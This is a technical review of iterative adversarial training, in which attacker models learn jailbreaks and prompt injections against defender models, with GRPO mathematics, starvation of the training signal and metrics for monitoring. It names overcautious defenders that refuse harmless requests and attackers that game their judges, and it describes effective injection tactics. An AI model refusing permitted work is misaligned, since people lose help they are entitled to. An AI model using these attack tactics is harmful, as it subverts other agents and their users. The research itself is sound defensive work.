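# Keeping red-team attackers effective as the target model improves: calibration in iterative adversarial training

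## How attacker and defender models are trained against each other

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone hostile does. An attack on a language model is usually text, such as a request worded so that the model gives help it should refuse, or an instruction planted in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while it works (a prompt injection). At first people did most of this by hand, which was expensive. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta needed more than 350 people and several months to gather 14 batches of attack prompts for its chatbot Llama 2-Chat. Iterative adversarial training gives the job to a second model. An attacker model writes the inputs, a defender model answers them, and a judge, which is a classifier or another language model, decides whether the defender misbehaved. Training then updates both models, and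 the cycle repeats.

The usual summary metric is the attack success rate (ASR). Some researchers define it as the share of attempts that succeed, and others as the share of test requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker with ten tries per request will look much stronger under the second definition.

### From a fixed target to repeated rounds

Training one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind. They had a 280-billion-parameter model write half a million questions, put them to a chatbot built on the same model, and used a smaller classifier to flag offensive replies. Before any training of the attacker, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, which came to 18,444 failures. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, and in the most aggressive setting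 the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot was not being retrained, so the attacker could keep using the one line of questioning it had found to work.

In 2023 Ge and colleagues trained the target along with the attacker. In each round the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had succeeded in the previous round, the target answered, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both measures became training data for the target. Both models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate selected examples. Over four rounds, the target's violation rate on a separate set of attack prompts fell from 31.4% to 4.8% as scored by the safety reward model. Human graders found a smaller drop, from 17.2%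 to 8.0%. The reward model's scores may overstate the improvement because the same model had helped select the training data.

The attacker's new prompts succeeded 29.7% of the time in the first round, then 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2% in the next three. The experiment stopped after the fourth round because successes had become too rare to supply enough training data for another. Ge and colleagues also tried GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for a string to append to a request. GCG drew the most harmful replies of any method in round one, but its effect weakened after a single round of hardening (training that lowers the target's failure rate under attack).

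The practice of training attacker and defender models together with reinforcement learning spread in 2025 and 2026, first in academic groups and at Meta, then in production at OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. Weaker, earlier attackers had helped train each production model since GPT-5.2.

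### One round, step by step

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, describe a loop that is plain enough to follow in detail.

1. The training code draws a seed, a short request in ordinary wording. The pool holds 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed to make it harder to handle. It reasons in a private section first, and only the finished prompt goes to the defender.
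3. The defender replies to that prompt.
4. The judge labels the reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and notes whether it is a refusal. Wen and colleagues treat "controversial" as unsafe.
5. The training code turns the labels into rewards and updates one of the two models. The defender earns reward for safe replies and for refusing when it should. The attacker gets the same sum with the sign reversed, plus a small term for keeping to the output format.

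The code freezes one model while it trains the other, and compares different outputs of the model being trained. To train the defender, it samples a group of replies to one attack. To train the attacker, it samples a group of attacks on one seed and gets one reply to each.

The ratio of attacker to defender training varies considerably between loops. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), each round consists of two attacker training jobs followed by one for the defender. In each attacker job, the attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful behaviours, 1,536 in all. The defender then trains on pairs of answers in which a short refusal is preferred to the harmful reply that an attack drew. The defender trains only if the attacker has produced at least four successful pairs, so a round with fewer leaves it unchanged.

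When the defender is an agent, the seed is a task. Wallace and colleagues choose a point in the defender's work, typically one tool response, and let the attacker rewrite the content there. The attacker can test drafts against the defender before submitting a final one. The code discards these trial runs and checks that a real adversary could have carried out the attack. An invalid attack earns zero. The code inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue from that point. Two final checks determine whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished its original task.

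### Reinforcement learning, GRPO and the KL penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, which provides no correct text to imitate, the training code samples some outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that the tokens in good outputs become more probable and those in bad outputs less probable.

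"Good" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict what score to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without that network. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The advantage of output i is

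Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, m the mean of the G rewards and s their standard deviation. Every token in the output receives that advantage. A positive value pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, and the algorithm clips the change so that no single batch moves the model far.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one seed, and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87. If none succeed, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 16 succeed. GRPO therefore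 learns only from informative groups, meaning those whose rewards differ.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly vary, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Some researchers therefore drop the division, but this shrinks the signal from prompts on which only a few samples succeeded. An attacker facing a hardened defender may have only those few successes to learn from.

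Without a constraint, a model in this kind of training will drift towards whatever text scores well, even if it is odd or repetitive. The standard constraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before the training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where p is the trained model's probability for the token and q is the reference model's. The estimate is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, and the mathematics runs used β = 0.04 with 64 samples per question.

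Perez and colleagues found that a small change in the weight of the KL penalty made a large difference to an attacker's behaviour against a fixed target. Their loss gave the penalty a weight between 0.3 and 0.4 and the reward the rest. At 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. The "invisible" collapse occurred at 0.3. The choice of reference model also matters. In an iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath*, the current model replaces the reference at the start of each iteration, so the small drifts the penalty permits can add up over many iterations.

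### Three arrangements

Many loops alternate, training one model for a number of steps while the other stays frozen, and then swapping them. Wen and colleagues train the defender first, while *DACE* (2026), a similar loop that also mixes past attacks into the defender's training, starts with the attacker. Alternation keeps the training problem an ordinary one because the model being trained faces an opponent that doesn't change. But someone has to choose how long each turn lasts, and the frozen model falls behind during it.

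The second arrangement updates two separate models together, from the same exchanges. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built AdvGame this way, arguing that alternating between the two models is inefficient and can be unstable. Wallace and colleagues also train both sides at once, with one attacker against a collection of defenders.

In strict self-play, one model plays both attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. An example is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. (Wallace and colleagues also call their method self-play, although their attacker and defenders are different models.) Sharing one set of weights removes the need for a second model, but Wen and colleagues object that the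 two roles pull those weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues normalise advantages separately for each role, a step they found critical, and their models did become harder to attack, so the conflict looks manageable at the sizes they tried, 3 to 14 billion parameters. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe to deploy as a defender. This objection is harder to answer, because normalisation does not remove that ability.

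*TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge, using attack prompts and replies produced in the loop, which several experts label by majority vote. This may keep the judge accurate as the attacks and replies change, but it also means that different versions of the judge produce the scores in rounds one and five, so those scores are not directly comparable.

### Why harmless requests belong in the mix

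If every seed were harmful, a defender could win every contest by refusing everything, because a refusal is always safe. Such a defender would be useless. Wen and colleagues prove that at the equilibrium of their game, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that a safe fallback, such as a refusal, is always available. If safety were the only reward, a defender that always refused would satisfy the theorem.

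In practice, adversarial training can produce a model that refuses almost every request, including harmless ones. When Liu and colleagues ran a competing hardening method, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful replies almost disappeared, but the share of harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark that the model answered also fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

To prevent over-refusal, training includes harmless seeds, commonly half of all seeds, and penalises the defender for refusing them. The attacker rewrites these seeds too, making them look suspicious while keeping them harmless. In both Wen's and Liu's loops, the attacker earns reward when the defender wrongly refuses one. Without this rewriting, the defender could learn to refuse any prompt that resembles the attacker's writing. For agents, the original task serves the same purpose as the harmless seeds. In *CoER* (2026), which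 deals with prompt injection, the defender earns positive reward only when it completes its task without being compromised, and some training runs contain no attack.

### A defender that does not stay put

An adversarial training loop has many settings to choose at the start, including the KL coefficient, the group size, the weight of the refusal reward against the safety reward, the share of harmless seeds, and the number of attacker steps for each defender step. It is natural to tune these by trial against the initial defender. But as the defender improves, adversarial pressure, meaning how hard the current attacker is for the current defender, changes even though the settings don't. A group of 16 attacks that used to contain four successes may now contain none, and a KL coefficient that kept the attacker's prompts readable may now keep the attacker too close to its starting point to find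 anything new.

The ASR will not reveal this by itself. A low figure at the end of a run is compatible with any of four outcomes:

- Lasting robustness: the defender withstands the current attacker, earlier attackers, and new ones from outside the loop.
- Disengagement: one side wins or loses nearly every contest, so results no longer separate better strategies from worse.
- Cycling: the attacker returns to earlier strategies because the defender has stopped guarding against them, and the low figure is a trough between two peaks.
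- A stable blind spot: both models settle while the defender keeps a weakness that the attacker never tries.

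## Why settings tuned on a weak target fail on a stronger one

Most settings in an adversarial loop suit a particular value of p, the probability that a single attack succeeds. If hardening the target lowers p from 0.30 to 0.01, the attacker may stop learning, or keep learning but from the wrong part of its reward.

### When every attempt gets the same score

GRPO learns only from informative groups, so what matters is how common those are. Suppose each of G attacks on a seed succeeds independently with probability p. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other group is informative:

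informative share = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, use this formula to explain why an attacker can't learn from a target it never beats. It gives these values:

| Success rate of one attack | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Group size needed for 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 99.7% | 100% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 27 |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | 55 |
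| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 280 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 2,812 |

When p is small, the share of groups that give the attacker any gradient is roughly G × p. A team that found groups of 8 adequate at p = 0.30 would need groups of about 280 at p = 0.01 to keep the same share, which means 35 times as many attacks, replies and judge calls for each seed. Below a success rate of 8.3%, most groups of 8 give the attacker no gradient. For groups of 16, the threshold is 4.2%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this threshold for GRPO in general, and puts the share of groups with no gradient at 85% at the worst point of training.

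The formula overestimates the share of informative groups because seeds differ in difficulty. If half the seeds succeed 60% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 30%, but only 49% of groups of 8 are informative. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that the true share of uninformative groups is never lower than the share calculated from the average success rate. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex in p, its average over seeds is at least its value at the average p.

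The gap appeared in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which used groups of 16. The attacker improved faster than the defender, and its median success rate rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three. The informative share rose from 39% to 89%, whereas the formula gives about 50% and nearly 100% for those success rates. If a defender hardened faster than its attacker improved, both the success rate and the informative share would fall.

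An uninformative group still affects the model if the loss includes a KL penalty. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analysed a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of 8. In 59% of 16,882 training steps the rewards did not vary, and that share grew from 54% early in the run to 62% late. In those steps, only the KL term updates the model. This would steadily pull an attacker with few informative groups back towards the reference model and away from whatever it had learned about the defender. Loss and accuracy curves may not reveal the problem, since *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that they can look stable while the updates achieve nothing.

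The defender loses its training signal in the same way. Each of its groups is several replies to one attack, and p is now the probability that a reply earns the reward. On harmful seeds, all G rewards are equal if the defender complies with everything, because every reply fails, or if it refuses everything, because every reply succeeds. Blanket refusal is particularly hard to escape because every reply to a harmless seed earns nothing, so GRPO has no helpful answer to reinforce.

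One model can lose its training signal while the other keeps it. If 4 of 16 attacks on a seed always work and the other 12 never do, the attacker's rewards vary within the group, but the defender's replies to any one of those attacks all earn the same reward. The reverse can also happen, and both models can lose their signal if one starts out much stronger than the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when neither model has prior training in its role, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The defender's safety reward then hardly varies, so they give the attacker a head start.

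### How much normalisation recovers

One reply, which is partly right, is that GRPO already handles this because it scores each attack against the others in its group. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) credits the group-relative comparison with "effectively addressing the issue of sparse jailbreak rewards", and *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes GRPO as well suited to sparse rewards. GRPO does reinforce a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group. In a group of 8, a lone success gets an advantage of +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4.

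But the loop has to sample the success first. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of 8 contain no successes. The positive advantages in a group sum to about 3.3 on average at p = 0.30 and 0.21 at p = 0.01, a 16-fold drop. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the drop is 21-fold, so normalisation recovers only a little of the lost signal. *Learning to Inject* doesn't rely on normalisation alone. It also compares each new attack with the best one found so far.

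*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a more hopeful interpretation of GRPO as a natural curriculum. Prompts that are too easy or too hard contribute nothing, so training concentrates on those at the edge of the model's ability. This works as long as some prompts are at that edge. A set of math problems usually spans a wide range of difficulty, but a hardened defender can make every seed on a fixed list too hard for the attacker at once.

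*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the normalisation argument. It trained the same 4-billion-parameter attacker with plain GRPO against several targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, single attempts succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano, 46% against GPT-4o-mini, 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained specifically to resist injections. Every run used normalisation, and it did not prevent the decline.

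PISmith traces the failure to two causes. When successes are very rare, GRPO reinforces the exact wording of the few it finds, so the attacker's outputs become increasingly alike and it stops exploring. Even if the attacker keeps exploring, the many failures in each group dilute the few successes. The paper's method, also called PISmith, addresses each cause separately. A bonus for varied output grows as the average reward falls, and a multiplier (5, for example) increases the advantage of successes when they are rare.

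They then removed each part in turn, attacking Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 other benchmarks. Plain GRPO averaged an ASR of 5% per attempt, the multiplier alone 9%, the exploration bonus alone 57%, and both together 87%. This suggests that loss of exploration was the larger problem, and that a stronger push on rare successes helps little until exploration produces enough of them. It also shows that a low ASR from plain GRPO is weak evidence of robustness, since Meta-SecAlign-8B looked nearly safe by that measure but was vulnerable to the full method.

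### Targets that starved their attackers

PISmith's corrections work only if the attacker succeeds at least occasionally. *Climbing the Hill*, by PISmith's developers and others, applied the method to two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases. When the attacker trained directly against either model, its ASR was zero, even with ten attempts per case. The exploration bonus could still change the attacker, but training had no successes to reinforce.

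Training on an easier target did not necessarily help against a harder one. An attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. After further training against Terra, its attack success rate (ASR) within ten attempts was 1.6%. Another attacker, trained on GPT-5-nano and then on GPT-5.6-Luna, initially succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra. After the same training against Terra, its ASR within ten attempts was 45.0%.

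Zero successes in 1,800 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%, the 95% upper bound. Even at that rate, only about one group of 8 in a hundred would be informative. The successes behind the 1.9% rate clustered on roughly 11 of 180 tasks (6.1%), which was enough to restart learning. If every task had been equally vulnerable, ten attempts at each would have broken about 17% of them.

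An attacker trained against a weak target can also learn habits that a stronger target has learned to reject. One attacker, trained against GPT-4o-mini, learned to order the agent openly to drop the user's task. Another, trained against GPT-5-nano, learned to present the injected task as a step in what the user wanted. After further training against GPT-5.6-Luna, the first attacker reached a success rate of 1.4% within ten attempts and the second 87.5%. Both had done well against their first target, so that success did not predict how they would do against the stronger one.

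These experiments swap one fixed target for another. The evidence is thinner for adversarial loops, where the same target gets harder to attack. In one case, MART ran short of successful attacks after four rounds. *Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*, a course report by three Stanford students (Villalta, Lopez and Correa), follows such a collapse in more detail. Their attacker uses PPO to choose how to edit an attack template over several turns of conversation, while a second model writes the edits. After each cycle, they trained the target, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, to answer the successful attacks safely.

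With the template writer fixed, the success rates at the end of the four cycles were 31%, 12.5%, 0% and 0%. With the template writer also trained on its own successes, they were 44%, 37.5%, 0% and 0%. Training both sides delayed the collapse by about a cycle. The attacker was still trying a wide range of edits, so the loss of exploration that plain GRPO suffered in *PISmith* doesn't explain the collapse. The target also ran out of new training data. In the run with the fixed writer, the third cycle added one successful attack to the existing 392, and the fourth added none.

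In the student report, PPO's second network, which predicts the reward, had an average error of 1.34 in the first cycle and 0.03 in the fourth. The error fell because nearly all the rewards were zero and therefore easy to predict, so a chart of it could be mistaken for progress. Each success rate comes from only 16 conversations, so 12.5% is two successes. The target also trained only on safe answers to attacks, so part of its apparent robustness may be a habit of refusing. The report is useful for seeing in detail how starvation develops, but not for estimating how often or how soon it happens.

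An attacker can avoid starvation. Wallace and colleagues report that in a large self-play run at OpenAI, the attacker's success dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Unlike most attackers, theirs could improve its odds by testing drafts before submitting one. Suppose a draft works 1% of the time and the attacker recognises a working draft when it sees one. With 20 independent drafts, the final attack succeeds about 18% of the time, and about 80% of groups of 8 attacks are informative, compared with 8% without testing. OpenAI's attacker also faced a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, so the run doesn't show what happens when the defender is the stronger of the two.

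### When the weights favour attacks that fail

Many attackers are rewarded for more than successful attacks. Self-RedTeam (Liu et al.) adds rewards for following the required format and preserving the seed's intent. Other training loops reward novelty to discourage repetition. Each extra term needs a weight, and a weight that suits one success rate can be badly wrong at another.

In an invented example, the reward is success + w × novelty, with w = 0.5, and the attacker can choose between two kinds of attack. Hardening the target makes both kinds ten times less likely to succeed.

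| | Success rate | Novelty | Average reward at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, before hardening | 60% | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Attack B, before hardening | 5% | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Attack A, after hardening | 6% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Attack B, after hardening | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.455 |

Attack A earns more than attack B as long as w is below the difference in success divided by the difference in novelty. Before hardening, that limit is 0.55 / 0.7, or about 0.79, so A earns more at w = 0.5. Hardening lowers the limit to 0.055 / 0.7, or about 0.079. With w still at 0.5, B now earns nearly three times as much as A, even though A is still twelve times as likely to succeed and 199 out of 200 attempts at B fail. An attacker that follows this reward will produce novel attacks that don't work.

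Normalisation makes this worse. When every attack in a GRPO group fails, the rewards differ only in w × novelty. The numerator and denominator of the advantage are then both proportional to w, so w cancels out, and the most novel failure gets the same large positive advantage whether w is 0.5 or 0.05. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of 8 contain only failures, and in all of those the attacker would train at full strength on novelty alone.

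Adding a constant to the denominator softens the effect. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.1 to the standard deviation, which would shrink the advantages in a group whose rewards barely differ. The cancellation also affects monitoring, because a count of informative groups based on the total reward would include these groups of failures. The count therefore has to use the success term alone.

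The nearest published case is *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, December 2024), which describes attackers trained at OpenAI against GPT-4 Turbo. Their success reward averaged the score from a general classifier of unsafe content with the score from a grader that checked whether the reply met the specific goal. The attackers mostly optimized for the easier score. They succeeded 79% to 89% of the time by the general classifier, but only 3% to 15% by the goal-specific grader. The problem did not arise in a separate experiment on prompt injection, where the goal-specific grader was the only measure of success. GPT-4 Turbo stayed fixed throughout, so the paper did not test the effect of hardening, but hardening creates the same imbalance by making one term of the reward much harder to earn than the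 others.

Beutel and colleagues multiplied success by their other terms, including novelty. In the invented example, multiplying would rank A above B both before and after hardening. Beutel and colleagues also warn that training suffers when any term gets too close to zero, and a hardened target pushes the success term toward zero.

Bullwinkel and colleagues have since described a related problem with rewards that sum several terms. After group normalisation, the terms that vary least lose their influence. A success-or-failure reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This variance falls from 0.21 at p = 0.30 to 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the success term loses influence after the target is hardened. Their remedy is to normalise each term separately, which a later section compares with other remedies.

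Extra reward terms can also help an attacker that starts with no success. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a reasoning model that at first had no success against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Their judge gave partial credit, and they also rewarded well-constructed attack prompts and concise reasoning that stayed on the task. The attacker reached an ASR of 79%. However, it had failed at first because it often recognised that it was writing attacks and censored itself, which a reward for its reasoning could correct directly. When the obstacle is the target's robustness, a well-written attack may earn the extra reward and still fail.

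### Judges and seeds that stop separating attacks

A judge's threshold can also become outdated. Liu, Kemik and colleagues, who test guardrails at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, score each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with policy and count anything below 0.25 as a break. A weak target's replies might fall on both sides of that line, but a hardened target might respond to a poor attack with a flat refusal, scored 1.0, and to a much better one with partial cooperation, scored 0.4. A success-or-failure reward would count both attacks as failures, so the team trains on the graded score and uses the threshold only to count wins.

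The same thing happens when a developer adds an input filter. If requests blocked by the filter and requests refused by the model both score zero, an attacker that learns to get past the filter gets no reward for doing so. Liu, Kemik and colleagues give partial credit for reaching the model.

A graded reward is useful only if partial scores measure progress. The Stanford students rewarded the attacker for how closely the target's reply resembled a harmful reference answer. Success peaked at 60%, no better than with the simple judge, and fell to 33% by the end of a short run.

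Seeds can stop being useful when they are too easy or too hard for the attacker. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reused the same 96 harmful behaviours in every round of a run. Even when the attacker was succeeding 40% of the time, about one group in nine gave no signal, which suggests that some behaviours had become reliably easy or remained out of reach. The test set had a similar problem. By the end of all three runs, the attacker could break the original defender on every test behaviour within eight attempts, so success within eight attempts could no longer show improvement. First-attempt success was still between 58% and 81%, so it could be used to compare the runs.

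As real successes become rare, judging errors also make up more of the reward. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes. If 30% of attacks truly succeed, about 2% of the rewarded ones are mistakes, but if only 1% truly succeed, about half are. GRPO gives a lone false success in a group of 8 the same advantage (+2.6) as a real one, and a quirk of the judge may be easier for the attacker to learn than a weakness in the defender.

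Several teams have seen signs of this in practice. When Liu, Kemik and colleagues checked wins by hand, they found that the reward could overstate the number of real breaks. In some cases the judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had marked a policy as violated when the reply did not violate it. The Stanford students found that their judge sometimes rewarded replies that merely repeated harmful text from the attack. Wallace and colleagues saw the extreme case when they tested GPT-5.6 by replaying a collection of prompt injections from human red-teamers. The grader recorded one success, which they found on inspection to be a grading error.

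## Measuring whether the attacker is too weak, too strong or gaming its score

To catch these failures early, a team should record several measures each round. These include the ASR, a graded score for how harmful the replies are, the share of informative groups, the variety of the attacks, and how faithful the attacks are to the seed requests. The team should also record how often the defender refuses harmless requests and how well it resists attackers kept out of training.

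### What to record each round

An ASR means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of p = 1%, where making 90 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to about 60% without any improvement in the attack. They also saw two attacks swap ranks when they changed how many replies each could collect and how one of them searched. A training loop should keep K fixed across rounds and log both the single-attempt success rate and the success rate within K attempts.

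The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its ASR was 96.0% when any reply without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for harmful content. On one target, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

The grading instructions came from StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because many reported jailbreaks drew replies of no use to anyone. A language model notes whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

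score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to refusals and to replies that agree to help but say nothing useful. On 1,361 replies that people had rated, it overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.484 for matching refusal phrases.

StrongREJECT still does well against newer judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, and StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%, but it counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successes. This error rate should be lower when most replies are flat refusals, which are easy to grade, but someone still needs to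 check the reported successes by hand once they become rare.

Attacks on agents need a different graded score, because an agent either makes the malicious tool call or doesn't. When testing Gemini, Google DeepMind's security team measured the edit distance between the agent's output and the call the attacker wanted (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). An agent that made the malicious call but left out the private data would count as a near miss.

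The share of informative groups should be calculated from the success term alone, for the reason given earlier. It should also be calculated separately for the attacker and the defender, because one can lose its training signal while the other keeps it.

Variety is best measured over successful attacks, since an attacker can produce many different attacks that fail. One measure is the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. Another is a tally of the tactics they use, which a language model labels. The tally is easier to interpret, and it shows when an attacker keeps rewording a single trick.

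Faithfulness means that the attack keeps the seed's goal. An attacker can rewrite a harmful seed as a harmless question and receive the reward when the target answers helpfully. To catch this, a second judge compares the reply with the original seed instead of the rewritten prompt.

The harmless requests used to measure refusals should include some that look suspicious, because a defender can pass an easy set while refusing anything that mentions crime or fiction. Among attackers kept out of training, a fixed library of published attacks takes little enough compute to run every round. Training a new attacker against the current defender takes much more, so most teams could only do it occasionally.

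These readings are most useful in combination:

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| ASR near zero, few informative attacker groups, attacker still beats earlier defenders | Attacker too weak for this defender | Train a new attacker with a larger budget |
| ASR near 100%, few informative groups on either side | Attacker too strong for this defender | See whether an earlier attacker gives mixed results |
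| ASR up, graded score or faithfulness down | Attacker gaming the judge, or judge counting harmless replies | Read a sample of successes |
| ASR steady or up, variety down | One trick repeated | Block the trick and see what ASR remains |
| ASR down, refusals of harmless requests up | Defender refusing indiscriminately | Test on harmless requests that look suspicious |
| ASR down, held-out attacks as successful as before | Defender has learned only this attacker's style | Widen the range of training attacks |
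| ASR steady or swinging, old attackers succeed again | Cycling | Build a cross-play matrix |
| ASR down on current, held-out and newly trained attackers, harmless requests still answered | Real hardening | Continue, and watch the informative share |

More than one row can apply at once.

### CHASE: more successes, weaker attacks

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports enough of these measurements from its training loop to show why the ASR can mislead. It trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker, Hermes 4, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then trained the Llama model to resist. The attacker's instructions asked it to rewrite each seed while keeping the intent, but gave no examples or tactics. The attacker learned by GRPO, with eight rewrites per seed.

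The attacker's reward is a product, a choice that a later section compares with adding terms:

R = bypass × intent

The bypass term is the StrongREJECT score of the defender's reply. The intent term, also between 0 and 1, is a second judge's rating of how far the reply fulfils the original seed. An attack therefore scores low if it gets a full answer to the wrong question, or if it stays faithful to the seed but the defender refuses. On 100 replies, the intent judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating from three humans, all co-authors of the paper.

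Defender training has two stages. The first is GRPO on about 800 original harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. Complying scores 0 and refusing scores at least 0.55, with a bonus for explaining the refusal and steering the user towards safe information. The defender already refused nearly all the originals and complied with nearly all the rewrites, so most groups gave little training signal, but its refusal rate on the rewrites still rose from 0% to 48%. In the second stage, the training code samples many replies from the resulting model, keeps the best refusal for each rewrite, and fine-tunes the model on those refusals together with helpful answers to harmless requests.

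Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the cycle three times. Each new attacker started from the previous one and trained against the latest defender. The graded scores below use the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. Dividing the attacker's graded score by its ASR gives the average quality of a successful attack.

| Round | Attacker ASR | Convincingness (out of 5) | Attacker's graded score | Graded score per success | Defender's mean score on held-out attacks |
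|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | – | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 4.79 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.83 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.115 |

The attacker's ASR rose between rounds one and three, but its graded score fell by more than half. The average successful attack scored less than a third as much in round three as in round one, so the ASR alone would have been misleading.

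This can happen because a "success" here is any reply that isn't a refusal. We can infer this from the published figures, where the graded score in every round equals the ASR multiplied by the average quality of the replies. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that the hardened defender forced the attacker to trade quality for quantity. The defender may also have begun to give harmless replies that the judge did not class as refusals, having earned a bonus for steering users towards safe information. In that case the rising ASR would partly reflect good behaviour by the defender. Or the attacker may have drifted towards milder requests despite the intent term. Intent scores for each round would help to separate these explanations, but they are missing from the round-by-round results.

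The results also differed between the two test sets, which the averages don't show. Between rounds two and three, the attacker's graded score, which reflects how much harm it could draw out, fell from 0.167 to 0.128 on BeaverTails but only from 0.311 to 0.306 on JailbreakBench.

The last column of the table comes from five attacks that were not part of the defender's training. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts in response to the target's replies, AutoDAN uses genetic search, PAP relies on persuasion, and the fifth translates requests into less common languages. The average score fell by 76% over three rounds. PAIR remained the most effective of the five, at 0.218 on BeaverTails and 0.278 on JailbreakBench. The translation attack's score on JailbreakBench rose from 0.040 to 0.104, though the attack remained weak.

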